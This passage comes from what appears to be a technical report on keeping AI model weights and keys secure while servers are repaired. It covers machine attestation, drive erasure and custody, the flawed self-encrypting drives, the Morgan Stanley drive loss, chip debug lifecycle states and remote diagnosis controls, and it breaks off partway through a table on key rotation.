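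All 91 tests pass, but they use synthetic evidence. The certificates chain to invented roots instead of Intel's or AMD's, and the tests skip the cryptographic check of accelerator reports. They show that the code decides correctly when given good or bad evidence, but not that a real server produces good evidence or that its memory protects the key.

Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of the software gave identical output across 5,948 files, which shows that others can reproduce the build. An owner who adopts the format should still run the whole exchange on the exact server model they plan to use, and repeat it with a deliberately wrong part or firmware version.

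An approved measurement doesn't make the software safe. Siddique points out that if the serving program has a function that exports plaintext weights, it still has that function after passing every check. Repair tools are likely to include such a function, because technicians want to see what is in memory when a machine malfunctions. The people who approve the serving software should check those tools for it.

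### Tying a report to a known machine

A valid signature can't show whether someone has extracted the signing key, and OPAQUE acknowledges this limit in its own format. Several schemes reduce the danger by tying each report to a known machine or place.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses the identifier that each processor's maker builds into its attestation evidence to check that the organisation has admitted a machine. When a machine arrives, the organisation reads the identifier from evidence that the maker has signed, and issues its own certificate for it. Before releasing keys, the key service checks the attestation report, then compares the identifier in the maker's evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. If a thief extracts a signing key from a second-hand processor and forges a report with it, this comparison fails, because the maker's certificate ties the key to an identifier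 that the organisation has not certified.

Sakurai certifies the identifier instead of the signing key because the key changes with every security update. The check adds only about 5 milliseconds to attestation on Intel machines. The prototype also handles AMD and Arm, although Sakurai tested Arm on an emulator because there was no production hardware. An organisation can revoke a machine's certificate at once, without waiting for the processor's maker.

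Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are a similar scheme that covers only Intel processors. The scheme uses a platform identifier, so an owner who resets a server after replacing a processor should expect to sign a new endorsement. With TEE Anchor, the owner should reread the identifier after any processor swap and issue a new certificate if it has changed.

TEE Anchor doesn't help if the thief took the key from one of the organisation's own machines. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset Intel machines when they deploy them, to clear information that could help someone forge reports later. Owners should also reset a server when it returns from repair.

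Who issues the certificates also matters when the servers are on a customer's premises. Microsoft (2026) observes that running AI on customer-owned hardware moves trust decisions from the cloud provider to the customer. If the customer certifies its own servers, the developer learns from TEE Anchor only that a server belongs to the customer, who may be the attacker. The developer would have to inspect and certify the servers itself instead, and would still have to trust the customer not to open them afterward.

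*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) ties the report to a data centre by adding a second signature. The processor signs a report on the protected virtual machine, and a TPM certified by the cloud provider signs a report on the host. The two reports share some startup measurements, so the key service can compare them and reject a pair from different machines. An attacker with a stolen processor key would also need a report signed by a certified TPM.

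Their prototype uses Intel processors on Google Cloud. AMD's technology doesn't yet record what a virtual machine loads after it starts, so the same comparison isn't possible there. TPMs are also slow. Sakurai quotes about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM, compared with 5 milliseconds for TEE Anchor, but the delay makes no practical difference to a server that requests its key once after a repair.

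The scheme assumes that the cloud provider keeps attackers away from the machines and certifies only TPMs that are in its data centres. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught attacking its own hardware would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for the company but less so for a single technician, who can profit from a theft without bearing much of that loss. In versions that rely on a physical TPM, a technician who steals a plug-in module may also take the evidence of location with it, so the provider should revoke a TPM's certificate before anyone removes it.

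The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a shared public register of processors and their locations. According to Sakurai, members may visit a machine or fit it with tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each entry. This suits organisations that don't trust one another, but it would be slow for routine repairs because every new processor would need a new entry and vote before its server could return to work.

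## Taking a machine out of service and erasing its parts

A key service can refuse new requests from a server that is due for repair, but the server may still hold keys and weights it received earlier. The owner has to destroy these while the server still works, because a server without power can't erase its drives or report the result. That largely determines the order of work:

| Step | Why it comes here | What goes wrong if it is skipped or late |
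|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the workload and stop new work from arriving | The service needs its keys until it has moved | Users lose the service, or new work brings the model back |
| 2. Withdraw the machine's right to request keys | Software that restarts by itself asks for keys again | The machine gets a fresh copy of a key the owner has just destroyed |
| 3. Destroy local keys | Erasing a drive takes power and a working controller | The drive leaves with a usable key |
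| 4. Obtain proof | The machine can report only while it runs | Nobody knows whether the erase command worked |
| 5. Remove power, including batteries | Memory keeps weights and keys while it has power | The technician opens a machine that holds plaintext |
| 6. Remove the part | Everything the part could erase is gone | A part removed earlier takes its secrets along |
| 7. Log its custody | The record has to start as the part leaves its slot | A drive can disappear without anyone noticing |

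Steps 2 and 3 are the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a technician destroys a server's keys at 10:00, while the server is still on the approved list. At 10:01 the monitoring software detects that the model has stopped and restarts it. The server passes attestation, because its firmware is fine, and by 10:02 it has the data key again. The server then leaves with that key, even though the record of the 10:00 erasure is accurate.

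Moving a training job used to require restarting from its last checkpoint, which tempts operators to postpone repairs or skip steps. Guo and Tomlinson describe a method that repeats less work, in which the surviving machines replay only the part of the training step that the lost machine was working on.

Step 5 calls for removing power rather than restarting because an OCP L.O.C.K. drive, for instance, can keep a cached access key through a warm restart. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that the next user of an accelerator may find remnants of the last job in its memory if software hasn't cleared them. During a repair, the next job to run on the accelerator may be a diagnostic program.

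Some servers let a technician remove a drive while the rest of the machine keeps running. In that case, the owner withdraws and destroys only that drive's keys. An escort has to watch the technician, because the model is still in the machine's memory.

Step 2 is the only part of the erasure that doesn't depend on the machine, because it happens at the key service. If a server has crashed or the owner suspects an intruder, Step 2 should come first, even if it interrupts service.

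### Clearing, purging and destroying

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines three methods of erasing storage. This is the July draft of Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-88, and NIST published the final version in September 2025.

| Method | Whom it stops | Techniques | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Someone who reads the drive through its normal connection | Overwriting, factory reset | Moderately sensitive data, if the owner accepts that a skilled person may recover some of it |
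| Purge | A state-of-the-art laboratory | The drive's own sanitize commands, including cryptographic erase | Sensitive data on a working drive that someone will use again |
| Destroy | A state-of-the-art laboratory; nobody can use the drive again | Melting, burning, disintegration | Failed drives, and drives that nobody will reuse |

Overwriting is a poor way to erase the flash drives in AI servers. They have spare capacity that ordinary write commands can't reach, and they move data around to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the server can address 900 GB. Overwriting every address may leave old data in the other 124 GB. More passes don't solve this, and their draft advises against the old practice of overwriting a drive many times, in some cases 39.

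Cryptographic erase is a form of purging that destroys the key and leaves the ciphertext in place, so it takes a fraction of a second on a drive of any size. The draft rules it out if someone turned on encryption after the drive already held sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. The draft also requires the owner to destroy every copy of the key, including backups. According to NIST's announcement of the final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the revision clarifies when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the drive.

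The draft suggests that buyers ask the vendor exactly what the command does, and it illustrates the need with a sample answer about an imaginary drive. That drive leaves its logs unencrypted, and they survive the erasure. If the location where it stores a key is defective, the drive tries to rewrite it and can still report success. Such defects are most likely on a failing drive, so an owner should be suspicious when one reports success.

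Destruction has become harder as drives store more data in less space. The draft advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, and says that bending a drive or shooting a hole in it may leave readable portions. For details of each technique, it refers readers to an industry standard, IEEE 2883, or to US National Security Agency specifications.

How thoroughly to erase a drive also depends on who will have it next. Under the draft, a drive stays under the owner's control if a technician services it on site under supervision, or if a maintenance contract protects the confidentiality of its data. A drive that the owner exchanges under warranty and won't get back is outside that control. Most returns for repair therefore put the drive outside the owner's control, and the owner should at least purge any drive that holds model weights before returning it.

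### A drive that no longer responds

A dead drive can't run an erase command or be overwritten, but its flash chips may be intact. If the fault is in the power circuit, a repair depot may be able to fix it and read the drive. Degaussing, which erases magnetic disks with a strong field, is unlikely to affect data in flash. Some drives fail only partly. They seem to work and may accept an erase command, but errors have made some areas unreachable.

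The owner of such a drive can keep it, destroy it on site, or, if its data was encrypted with a key that was never stored on the drive, destroy the key.

The first requires giving each drive its own external key in advance, which the drive never stores permanently. When drive 17 dies, the owner destroys its key, K₁₇, and the drive's contents become unreadable wherever the drive is. The owner can't destroy the model's data key D instead, because every other server still needs it. On a L.O.C.K. drive, K₁₇ would be a remote party's access key, since destroying an epoch key requires a working drive.

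This method costs almost nothing per drive and also works on stolen drives. To prove the erasure, the key service's records should show that K₁₇ existed before anyone wrote data to the drive and that every copy is gone. The method fails if a copy survives, for example on the server's boot drive. It can also fail if the maker designed the drive badly, because such a drive may be able to decrypt its data without K₁₇.

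Keeping the drive avoids that reliance. The owner must arrange a media-retention contract, such as NVIDIA's for DGX systems, before the drive fails. The owner gives up the vendor's analysis of the fault, and keeping the drive doesn't erase its data. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 servers need 7 to 37 replacement drives a year, so after five years the owner would have 35 to 185 dead drives in storage, plus any that Meta's figures count as PCIe devices. Nobody uses these drives day to day, so an insider could take one unnoticed. They should be kept in a locked room, counted regularly and destroyed by a set date.

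Destroying the drive on site removes the risk of theft in storage or transport. But few data centres have a furnace, and a coarse shredder may leave a flash chip whole because the chip is much smaller than the drive. A practical compromise is to crush the drive on site, in front of a witness, and send the fragments for incineration. A courier who stole the fragments would then need a laboratory to recover any data from them.

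Owners should give every drive an external key from its first day, because this is the only one of these measures that still helps after a drive has left. If the records leave any doubt about the key, or the drive held the plaintext of a frontier model, they should also keep and destroy the drive. The decision to keep and destroy an accelerator board depends partly on cost, because a board is worth far more than a drive.

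### The self-encrypting drives that failed

Drives have failed to tie their encryption to the user's secret before. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) analysed nine solid-state drives with built-in encryption. Their three manufacturers made about 60 per cent of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018.

| Drives | Verdict on the encryption |
|---|---|
| Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300; Samsung T3 and T5 portable drives | Compromised |
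| Sandisk X600 | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Depends on the settings |
| Samsung 950 PRO | Probably safe |

The attacker needed physical possession of a switched-off drive. On several drive models, the researchers could then recover all the data without a password. On the T5, they confirmed the underlying flaw but didn't build a complete attack.

The most serious fault was that the password did not contribute to the encryption key. The drive held everything it needed to decrypt the data and only checked the password, so an attacker who got past that check could read everything. If an owner had "erased" such a drive by destroying its password, the data would have remained readable. The 840 EVO had a different fault, which could leave an unprotected copy of its key on the drive after a user first set a password. The drive spread writes across the flash to reduce wear,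 so writing the protected copy did not necessarily overwrite the old one.

Microsoft's BitLocker made matters worse by turning off its own encryption whenever a drive supported hardware encryption. Microsoft reversed this default in a preview version of Windows after the disclosure. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* reports that Crucial issued corrected firmware for all its affected drives, and that Samsung did so for its portable drives but advised EVO owners to use software encryption. In a statement collected by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, Seagate said its drives had certified protections against these threats, though Meijer and van Gastel had not tested any Seagate drives.

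Later designs address both faults. Samsung told the researchers that from the 850 EVO onwards it stored the key material at a fixed place in the flash, where a new copy replaces the old one. L.O.C.K. calculates its media secret from the owner's keys, so there is no password check to bypass. Its specification is also public, as Meijer and van Gastel had recommended. They blamed the flaws partly on a complicated standard that had no reference implementation, which left each manufacturer to invent its own secret scheme.

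The study covered drives for personal computers, so it doesn't show how good the encryption in data centre drives was then or is now. Its main advice, to add software encryption rather than rely on the drive alone, still applies. A model file that the owner has encrypted under D stays protected on a flawed drive, but everything else on the drive needs the server's own encryption.

### Checking erasure by sampling

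Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it enough to check that the erasure tool finished without errors, and don't ask owners to read back erased drives unless their organisation requires it. An owner who wants more assurance can test a sample by noting the contents of some blocks before the erasure and checking afterwards that those contents are no longer readable.

Suppose a fraction p of all erasures fail. The chance that n randomly chosen drives all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, set this chance to 5 per cent:

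- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n

If 300 drives all pass, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of all 300 passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent.

An erasure failure rate of one per cent may still be too high. An owner who retires 8,000 drives at once and tests 300 could find no failures even if nearly 80 drives in the batch are still readable. Ordinary repairs remove only 37 drives a year from a fleet of 1,000 servers, so it would take eight years to collect a sample of 300, and the owner might as well test every drive.

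Sampling also can't find a fault that the test doesn't look for. The tester reads the drive through its normal connection, which doesn't reach the spare flash. 300 drives of the same design would all pass even if each kept a hidden copy of its key.

Sampling is also unlikely to catch a drive that a technician deliberately leaves unerased. If one of the 8,000 is unerased, a random sample of 300 has less than a 4 per cent chance of including it. That calculation assumes the tester draws from all the drives, so if the technician keeps the unerased drive out of the batch, the chance is zero. The owner can catch this only by matching the serial number of every drive that left a server against the list of drives erased or destroyed. Someone other than the technician should do the matching.

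### Rules for repairs, tools and people

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, has three controls that apply to this work. Private owners can adopt them too.

**MA-2, controlled maintenance,** covers off-site repair. A designated person must approve the removal of any component, and staff must first erase the information that the organisation has specified. After the repair, they check that the security controls it may have affected still work. An organisation that specifies only "model weights" could comply while shipping a management controller that still holds passwords, so it should base its list on the inventory of parts. A dead drive can't erase itself to meet this rule, so it should stay on site unless destroying an external key has already made it unreadable.

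**MA-3 (maintenance tools)** requires the organisation to approve, control and monitor the equipment that technicians use. Its enhancements, which are additional requirements for more sensitive systems, require staff to inspect tools for tampering and check diagnostic software for malicious code. If a tool may contain the organisation's data, another enhancement requires staff to confirm that it contains none, erase or destroy it, keep it on site, or get explicit permission to remove it. A technician's laptop with a copy of a crashed server's memory may contain the data key, so it needs the same treatment as a drive.

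MA-5 (maintenance personnel) requires a list of authorised people and companies. Anyone who works without an escort must have the necessary access rights. Everyone else needs a supervisor who has those rights and enough technical knowledge to understand the work. A security guard who can't tell a network card from a RAID card wouldn't qualify. For high-impact systems, an enhancement applies when technicians lack clearance. Before they start, staff must clear all volatile memory and remove or disconnect all permanent storage, then lock it away. If this is impossible, as with soldered flash, the organisation needs another safeguard.

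These controls resemble the removal sequence, but they leave the owner to work out the order. They also do little good unless someone checks that the contractor follows them.

### How Morgan Stanley lost track of its drives

In 2016, the brokerage Morgan Stanley Smith Barney closed two data centres and hired a moving company to remove about 4,900 devices, many of which held no data. The equipment included 53 storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives in total, some containing unencrypted customer records. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later fined the firm $35 million. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022).

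The moving company had no experience destroying data. Under the contract, a specialist subcontractor was to wipe the drives and resell them. The subcontractor recorded each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could open at any time, but nobody there looked at it. Early in the project, the moving company dropped the specialist and began selling unwiped drives to another firm, which believed they had already been wiped. Morgan Stanley didn't react when the database entries and certificates of destruction stopped.

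The new buyer issued certificates that confirmed only that it had taken possession of the devices. The moving company forwarded them as "certificates of destruction", and Morgan Stanley filed them without reading them. Morgan Stanley also kept paying for wiping that nobody did. In its yearly reviews, it lowered the moving company's risk rating from moderate to low.

Morgan Stanley learned of the problem in October 2017, when a consultant in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of its drives in an online auction and could read the data on them. The firm notified about 15 million customers in July 2020. In 2021 it recovered another 14 drives, 13 of which held at least 140,000 pieces of personal information in total. Most of the drives are still missing.

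Two of Morgan Stanley's technical mistakes could just as easily expose model weights. The arrays spread each file across several drives, so a thief needs most of the drives in the right order to read it. The firm's rules therefore required transporting the drives separately or using secure transport, but the movers left them in their cabinets. If a server's drives were kept together in the same way, a thief could just as easily reassemble a decrypted model spread across them.

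Morgan Stanley also turned on encryption too late. Devices at its branches could encrypt their data, but the firm didn't enable this until 2018, and because of a manufacturer's flaw the encryption protected only data written afterwards. The firm later checked its records and found that 42 of these devices were missing. Destroying their keys would have left the older data readable, which is why the NIST draft rules out cryptographic erase in such cases.

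In 2017 the moving company destroyed 244 drives from 61 servers, but the serial numbers on its certificate didn't match Morgan Stanley's list because each drive carried several serial numbers and the two companies had recorded different ones. By then nobody could inspect the drives, so Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers to confirm that both sets of numbers belonged to the same drives.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends custody tracking for discarded hardware to keep people from recovering model weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise recording each drive when it arrives, when it leaves its last machine, and when it reaches the place of erasure. Staff should scan the same barcode each time. An owner with only the final record can prove that some drives were erased but can't tell how many never got there.

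## Diagnosing a fault without unlocking secrets

Erasing a machine before a repair also destroys evidence of what went wrong. An engineer investigating a crash wants the contents of memory, the chip's internal registers and the logs from the last few minutes. On an AI server, the memory holds the weights, the registers hold whichever weights the chip was multiplying, and any of these records may contain a key. The data key is only 32 bytes long, or 64 characters in the hexadecimal notation that most logs use. A cap on how much data leaves the site therefore makes the weights hard to take but doesn't protect the key.

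### From error counters to full debug access

Engineers should start with the least revealing method and go further only if it doesn't explain the fault.

| Method | What the engineer learns | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Error counters | Number, type, time and location of errors | Almost nothing about the model |
| Built-in self-test | Pass or fail, and which addresses failed | Nothing from memory, if the chip reports only results |
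| Test workload with dummy weights | Whether the fault appears under realistic load | Layer sizes, if the test copies the real model's |
| Filtered crash dump | Part of the machine's state when it failed | Whatever the filter misses |
| Full debug access | Any register or memory location | Weights, keys and user data |

Good error counters record the cause of a failure without recording the data. When Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, has a fatal error, it writes the reason to a register that outside equipment can read and clears the keys in its working key store. CHIPS Alliance specifies that this record survives a restart, but it is lost when the power goes off, so someone has to copy it before the technician unplugs the server.

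A memory self-test writes known patterns to every address and reads them back. This overwrites the weights, which is useful before a repair, but the test can't reach rows that the accelerator has already replaced with spares. Self-tests are much safer than scan access, in which test equipment shifts the internal state of a chip's circuits out through a port. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes how the chip blocks scan access in production so that nobody can use it to extract secrets.

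Some faults appear only when the chip is hot and busy, so the next step is to run a full workload with dummy weights. Random numbers are easy to generate, but a public model of similar size gives more realistic data patterns. Neither will reveal a fault that depends on the exact values in the private model.

A crash dump is a copy of memory and registers that software saves when a machine fails. If the model ran in a TEE, a dump by the host's operating system should contain only ciphertext from the protected region, but a dump from inside that region contains plaintext. A filter that searches for the 32 bytes of the data key will miss a copy stored in another form, and it can't detect weights, which look like any other numbers. A safer filter removes everything except a list of approved fields, such as error codes and firmware versions. The unfiltered dump should go to encrypted storage so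 that it doesn't become another readable copy of the secrets on a drive.

Small leaks of weights add up slowly. Suppose each filtered dump still contains 64 MB of a one-terabyte model, or 0.0064 per cent. If all 265 accelerator faults a year in a fleet of 1,000 servers produce a dump, and no two overlap, the vendor receives 17 GB in a year, or 1.7 per cent of the model. That is probably of little use to a thief. But one dump containing the data key is enough to decrypt the whole model file.

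Full debug access lets an engineer stop a processor, read its registers and change its memory. OpenTitan's *SoC Debug Control (soc_dbg_ctrl)*, which covers OpenTitan as part of a larger chip, divides debugging into four categories:

- **Category 1:** software on the chip debugs itself, with no special permission from the hardware.
- **Category 2:** external equipment uses the debug features available to customers, such as control over running programs. The owner authorises this.
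- **Category 3:** external equipment dumps whole memory arrays or scans internal circuits. The vendor authorises this with a secret unique to the part.
- **Category 4:** external equipment does the same on a pre-production chip, which contains no secrets and needs no authorisation.

An owner can require Category 2 permission for Category 3, so the vendor can't use its most powerful tools without the owner's consent. OpenTitan adds no security controls to Category 1 because software already governs it. This is too lenient for model weights, because anyone who can attach a software debugger to the serving program can read what the program reads.

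### What changes when a chip leaves production

Chips record their lifecycle stage in fuses, and this record determines which test and debug ports work. A chip in normal service is in the production state. Debug unlock opens its ports temporarily, the RMA state opens them permanently, and the scrap state disables the chip.

| Transition | Who authorises it | What becomes unreadable | Can anyone undo it? |
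|---|---|---|---|
| Production to debug unlock, Caliptra | Whoever holds a signing key that the chip recognises; someone must also set a physical pin | The chip's working copies of its device secret and field entropy | Yes, with a cold restart |
| Production to debug unlock, OpenTitan in a larger chip | The owner for Category 2, the vendor for Category 3 | Keys from normal operation, because the chip derives different ones | Yes, the debugger can relock the port |
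| Production to RMA, Caliptra | Whoever holds the RMA token; someone must also set a physical pin | Working copies of the device secret and field entropy | No |
| Production to RMA, OpenTitan | The chip maker, with a token unique to the device | Everything the owner stored in the chip's flash, and the owner's keys | No |
| Any state to scrap, both designs | Nobody's consent or token is necessary; Caliptra requires a physical pin | Caliptra: secrets in fuses. OpenTitan: working keys | No |

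In its hardware specification, CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's secrets after debug unlock as "temporarily zeroized" in one place and "irreversibly destroyed" in another. The first description fits the design better, because the chip wipes the copies in its registers but the fuses keep the originals, and a cold restart loads them again. Wiping the registers therefore doesn't protect the secrets from a laboratory that can read fuses directly.

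OpenTitan goes further by having hardware erase the owner's flash and confirm the erasure before a chip can enter RMA. The chip also mixes its lifecycle state into the keys it derives, so in RMA it can't recreate its production keys. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* explains that the chip maker, who holds the RMA token, therefore can't use RMA to impersonate a customer or decrypt the customer's data.

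An attacker has practically no chance of guessing the token, because it is 128 bits long and the chip permits only 24 lifecycle changes and attempts in total over its lifetime. The chip counts each attempt before checking the token, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting the power halfway through. But a vandal could use up the attempts and leave the chip stuck in its current state.

The same OpenTitan document rules out debug unlock for production chips, though the version for larger chips does not. To make unlocking safer, the chip would have to limit session length and the number of restarts. Even then, outside equipment could take over the chip without its processor detecting it.

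Both designs also offer a production state called PROD_END, from which a chip can never enter RMA. In CHIPS Alliance's documentation, the hardware specification allows debug unlock in PROD_END, but the access table in the *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* shows no such access. Buyers therefore shouldn't assume that PROD_END prevents debugging.

Scrapping a Caliptra chip involves erasing the secrets in its fuses. *Tidying Up*, a blog post from the open-source chip company ZeroRISC, explains that the chip has to blow fuses a few at a time, that a small fraction never blow, and that the power may fail partway through. In ZeroRISC's design, the chip marks a group of fuses as erased before blowing them, so the processor won't use a half-erased secret after a power failure. Because some of the mark's own fuses may never blow, the chip can accept the mark if, for example, more than 90 per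 cent of them have blown.

### Signed requests for one device

To open debugging on a Caliptra chip in production, an engineer needs a signature made for that particular chip:

1. The engineer sets the debug pin and restarts the chip, which wipes its working copies of the device secrets.
2. The engineer requests a debug level.
3. The chip returns its 32-byte identifier and a random 48-byte number.
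4. Whoever holds the signing keys for that level signs this challenge twice, with a conventional signature and a quantum-resistant one.
5. The chip compares the signer's public keys with a fingerprint in its fuses, checks both signatures and opens that level.

The identifier restricts the approval to one chip, and the random number prevents the approval from being reused. By default a chip can have eight access levels, each with its own keys. A vendor could let its depots sign approvals for limited tests and keep the keys for full access at headquarters. The manufacturer installs the fingerprints, so the owner has no say unless the contract grants it.

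Other chip makers leave the decision to the customer. Texas Instruments' *Secure Debug User Guide* describes a customer-signed certificate that opens debugging only on the processor cores it names. The customer then has to guard the signing key. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* warns that signing with a private key on the connected chip, rather than in a hardware security module, could expose the key to third parties. A hardware security module is a device that signs without releasing its key.

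With Caliptra, someone has to set the debug pin before the chip starts. An engineer who waits for an accelerator to fail before opening its debug port therefore has to restart it, which may remove the conditions that caused the fault.

Caliptra clears only its own secrets, and a chip can go from locked to unlocked without losing power. The weights may therefore still be in the accelerator's main memory when the debug port opens, unless the chip's designer has arranged to clear them. The owner should overwrite that memory and switch the accelerator off before anyone requests an unlock.

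### The maintenance role in FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores and uses keys. It provides a maintenance role for anyone servicing a module or running diagnostics on it. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, however, the standard requires only the crypto officer role, so a certified module may have no maintenance role.

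The previous standard, FIPS 140-2, as reproduced in Mozilla's *VE 03*, required a module with a maintenance role to zeroize all plaintext secret and private keys, and any other unprotected critical security parameters, whenever someone entered or left that role. Zeroizing on entry stops the technician from reading working keys, and zeroizing on exit removes test keys that the technician loaded and could have copied.

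In many places, FIPS 140-3 replaces the term "critical security parameters" with "sensitive security parameters". atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) explains that the new term includes public parameters as well as critical ones. ZeroRISC reports that the general duty to zeroize now covers all unprotected sensitive parameters, including public keys. The maintenance rule probably has the same scope now, so an owner who copies the old wording into a contract may leave out public keys. That could matter because a technician who replaces the public key used to check firmware signatures can install their own firmware.

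The exact wording depends on the edition. FIPS 140-3 follows the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. A third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, appeared in February 2025. The owner should ask the vendor which edition and clause its certificate relies on, and exactly what the module zeroizes on entry and exit.

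Following the rule doesn't protect the weights, because they are not security parameters. A module may destroy the data key while the accelerator next to it still holds the decrypted model.

### Diagnosis over a network

A vendor's engineer may investigate the fault remotely before anyone opens the machine. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue also known as SP 800-53, covers this in control MA-4. With its enhancements and the catalogue's advice on temporary credentials, a session on an AI server could go like this:

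1. Someone who understands both the system and its security approves the session, and the relevant staff learn when it will take place.
2. The owner moves the workload elsewhere, withdraws the server's right to request keys, and clears the keys and weights from memory.
3. The engineer receives a credential that works only for this session. Logging in takes more than one factor, and nobody can replay a recorded login.
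4. The engineer connects over an encrypted path, separate from other traffic.
5. The owner logs the session, and someone reviews the log for unusual behaviour.
6. The owner ends the session, verifies that the connection has closed and cancels the credential.

Step 2 is specific to model weights, and the other steps can't replace it. If the engineer has already copied a key, closing the connection doesn't recover it, and a log only shows afterwards that it was copied.

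Contracts often refer to NIST's baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact. CSF Tools' *MA-4* lists the parts of the control in each baseline. The basic control applies even at the low baseline and requires general approval, strong authentication, records and session termination. No baseline includes approval of each session, a separate path, encryption or the check that the connection has closed, so an owner who wants these has to put them in the contract.

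The high baseline requires the engineer's own computer to be about as secure as the server it connects to. Otherwise the owner must remove the faulty component and erase it before the work, then check it for malware before reconnecting it. Few support laptops are as well protected as a frontier developer's servers, so the owner may prefer to supply the computer.

### The management controller

The engineer will often connect to the management controller, because it keeps working when the server has crashed. The controller can restart the server and install firmware. It also relays the remote console, so if a technician types a disk's recovery key into the console, the keystrokes pass through the controller.

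In chips with the full Caliptra subsystem, the management controller or a similar component also supplies the firmware at startup. Caliptra checks the signatures, so an intruder in the controller can't supply firmware of their own. They could still supply an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the chip's fuses block it.

OpenTitan warns that an attacker could attack a production machine by attaching a device to the debug pins on its motherboard. If the server's designer has connected the management controller to those pins and the chip permits debugging, an intruder may be able to carry out the same attack without opening the case.

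MA-4 should therefore apply to the controller as well as the host. Each controller should have its own password and be on a restricted network. It should send its logs to another machine as it writes them, because an intruder who takes over the controller can delete the local copy. After a vendor's session, the owner should change the controller's credentials and check its firmware.

### Returning an accelerator with intermittent memory errors

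Suppose one of the eight accelerators on a B200 board has an uncorrectable memory error about once every 40 hours under load, and the vendor wants the board back. Accelerator memory faults caused more than a fifth of the interruptions that Meta classified on its 32,000-GPU training job, so owners of large fleets should prepare for this case.

After moving the workload and withdrawing the server's right to request keys, the owner's staff save the error counters. They then run the memory self-test and load a public model to try to reproduce the fault. If errors occur at random, the chance of seeing at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/40):

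- after 24 hours, 45 per cent
- after 120 hours, 95 per cent

A one-day test would therefore miss the fault more often than not. A reasonably reliable one occupies the server for five days.

| Evidence | Send it to the vendor? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, firmware versions, hours in use | Yes | Helps link the fault to a production batch or software version |
| Error counts, times and memory locations | Yes | Shows whether errors cluster in one part of the memory |
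| Temperatures and voltages | Yes | Shows whether heat or power triggers the fault |
| Self-test results, and the public model with its settings | Yes | Lets the vendor repeat the tests |
| Positions of flipped bits | Yes, without the surrounding data | Shows the pattern of corruption |
| Raw memory and full crash dumps | No | May contain weights, keys and user data |
| Application logs | Only approved fields | May contain users' requests and credentials |
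| Drives, passwords and recovery keys | No | The vendor doesn't need them to find a memory fault |

If the accelerator lets software read the damaged data, the owner can work out which bits flipped by comparing it with the model file on a protected machine. The file has the correct values because weights don't change while the model runs. Suppose a byte should be 10110010 but the memory returns 10111010. Marking each position where the two differ with a 1 gives 00001000, so the fifth bit flipped. The owner can tell the vendor this without revealing the other seven bits.

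The vendor still loses the data that surrounded the error, the exact sequence of reads and writes, and the state of the chip's circuits when it failed. The vendor can object that some faults can't be reproduced without these, since an error may occur only with a particular pattern of data, at a particular temperature, after hours of the same work. A depot that can't find the fault may return the board or pass it on to another customer, only for it to fail again.

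This objection is a good reason to collect more evidence before the board leaves, but not to ship it unerased. Shipping cuts the power anyway, so the memory is very unlikely to hold useful data when it reaches the depot. The objection is stronger for permanent storage. When an OpenTitan chip enters RMA, for example, it erases the owner's code, and a fault that depended on that code may disappear too.

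Several compromises give the vendor more information about the fault. In the least revealing one, the vendor supplies a diagnostic program, and the owner runs it and sends back the approved fields. The owner can also run the public model on the board until the fault recurs, with the vendor's engineer connected under MA-4. For a fault that needs full debug access, the engineer can bring equipment to a locked room at the owner's site and leave behind anything that has stored data. If the fault appears only with the private model, the owner's own engineers should examine the raw data and answer the vendor's questions about it. This is slow, and the vendor may have to teach them what to look for.

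Before the board leaves, the owner and vendor should also agree on which lifecycle states the vendor may use, since an accelerator may follow neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan. If the vendor uses only a temporary debug unlock, the same chips can come back and go through admission as if they were new. If the vendor moves them to an irreversible RMA state, they can't return to production, and the owner should expect replacements.

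## Changing keys remotely

A repair at one site can force the owner to change keys at all the others, for example if a technician may have copied a key that every site shares. Nobody can visit a thousand sites for that, so the change has to go over the network. Four events call for key changes, and each needs a different response:

| Event | Data key | Encrypted weights | Device identity | Hardware |
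|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine rotation | Re-wrap | Leave | Leave | Keep |
| Completed repair | Re-wrap if the site's wrapping key, or a credential for using it, may have left | Leave, unless the data key may have left | Register new parts and strike off removed ones | Keep |
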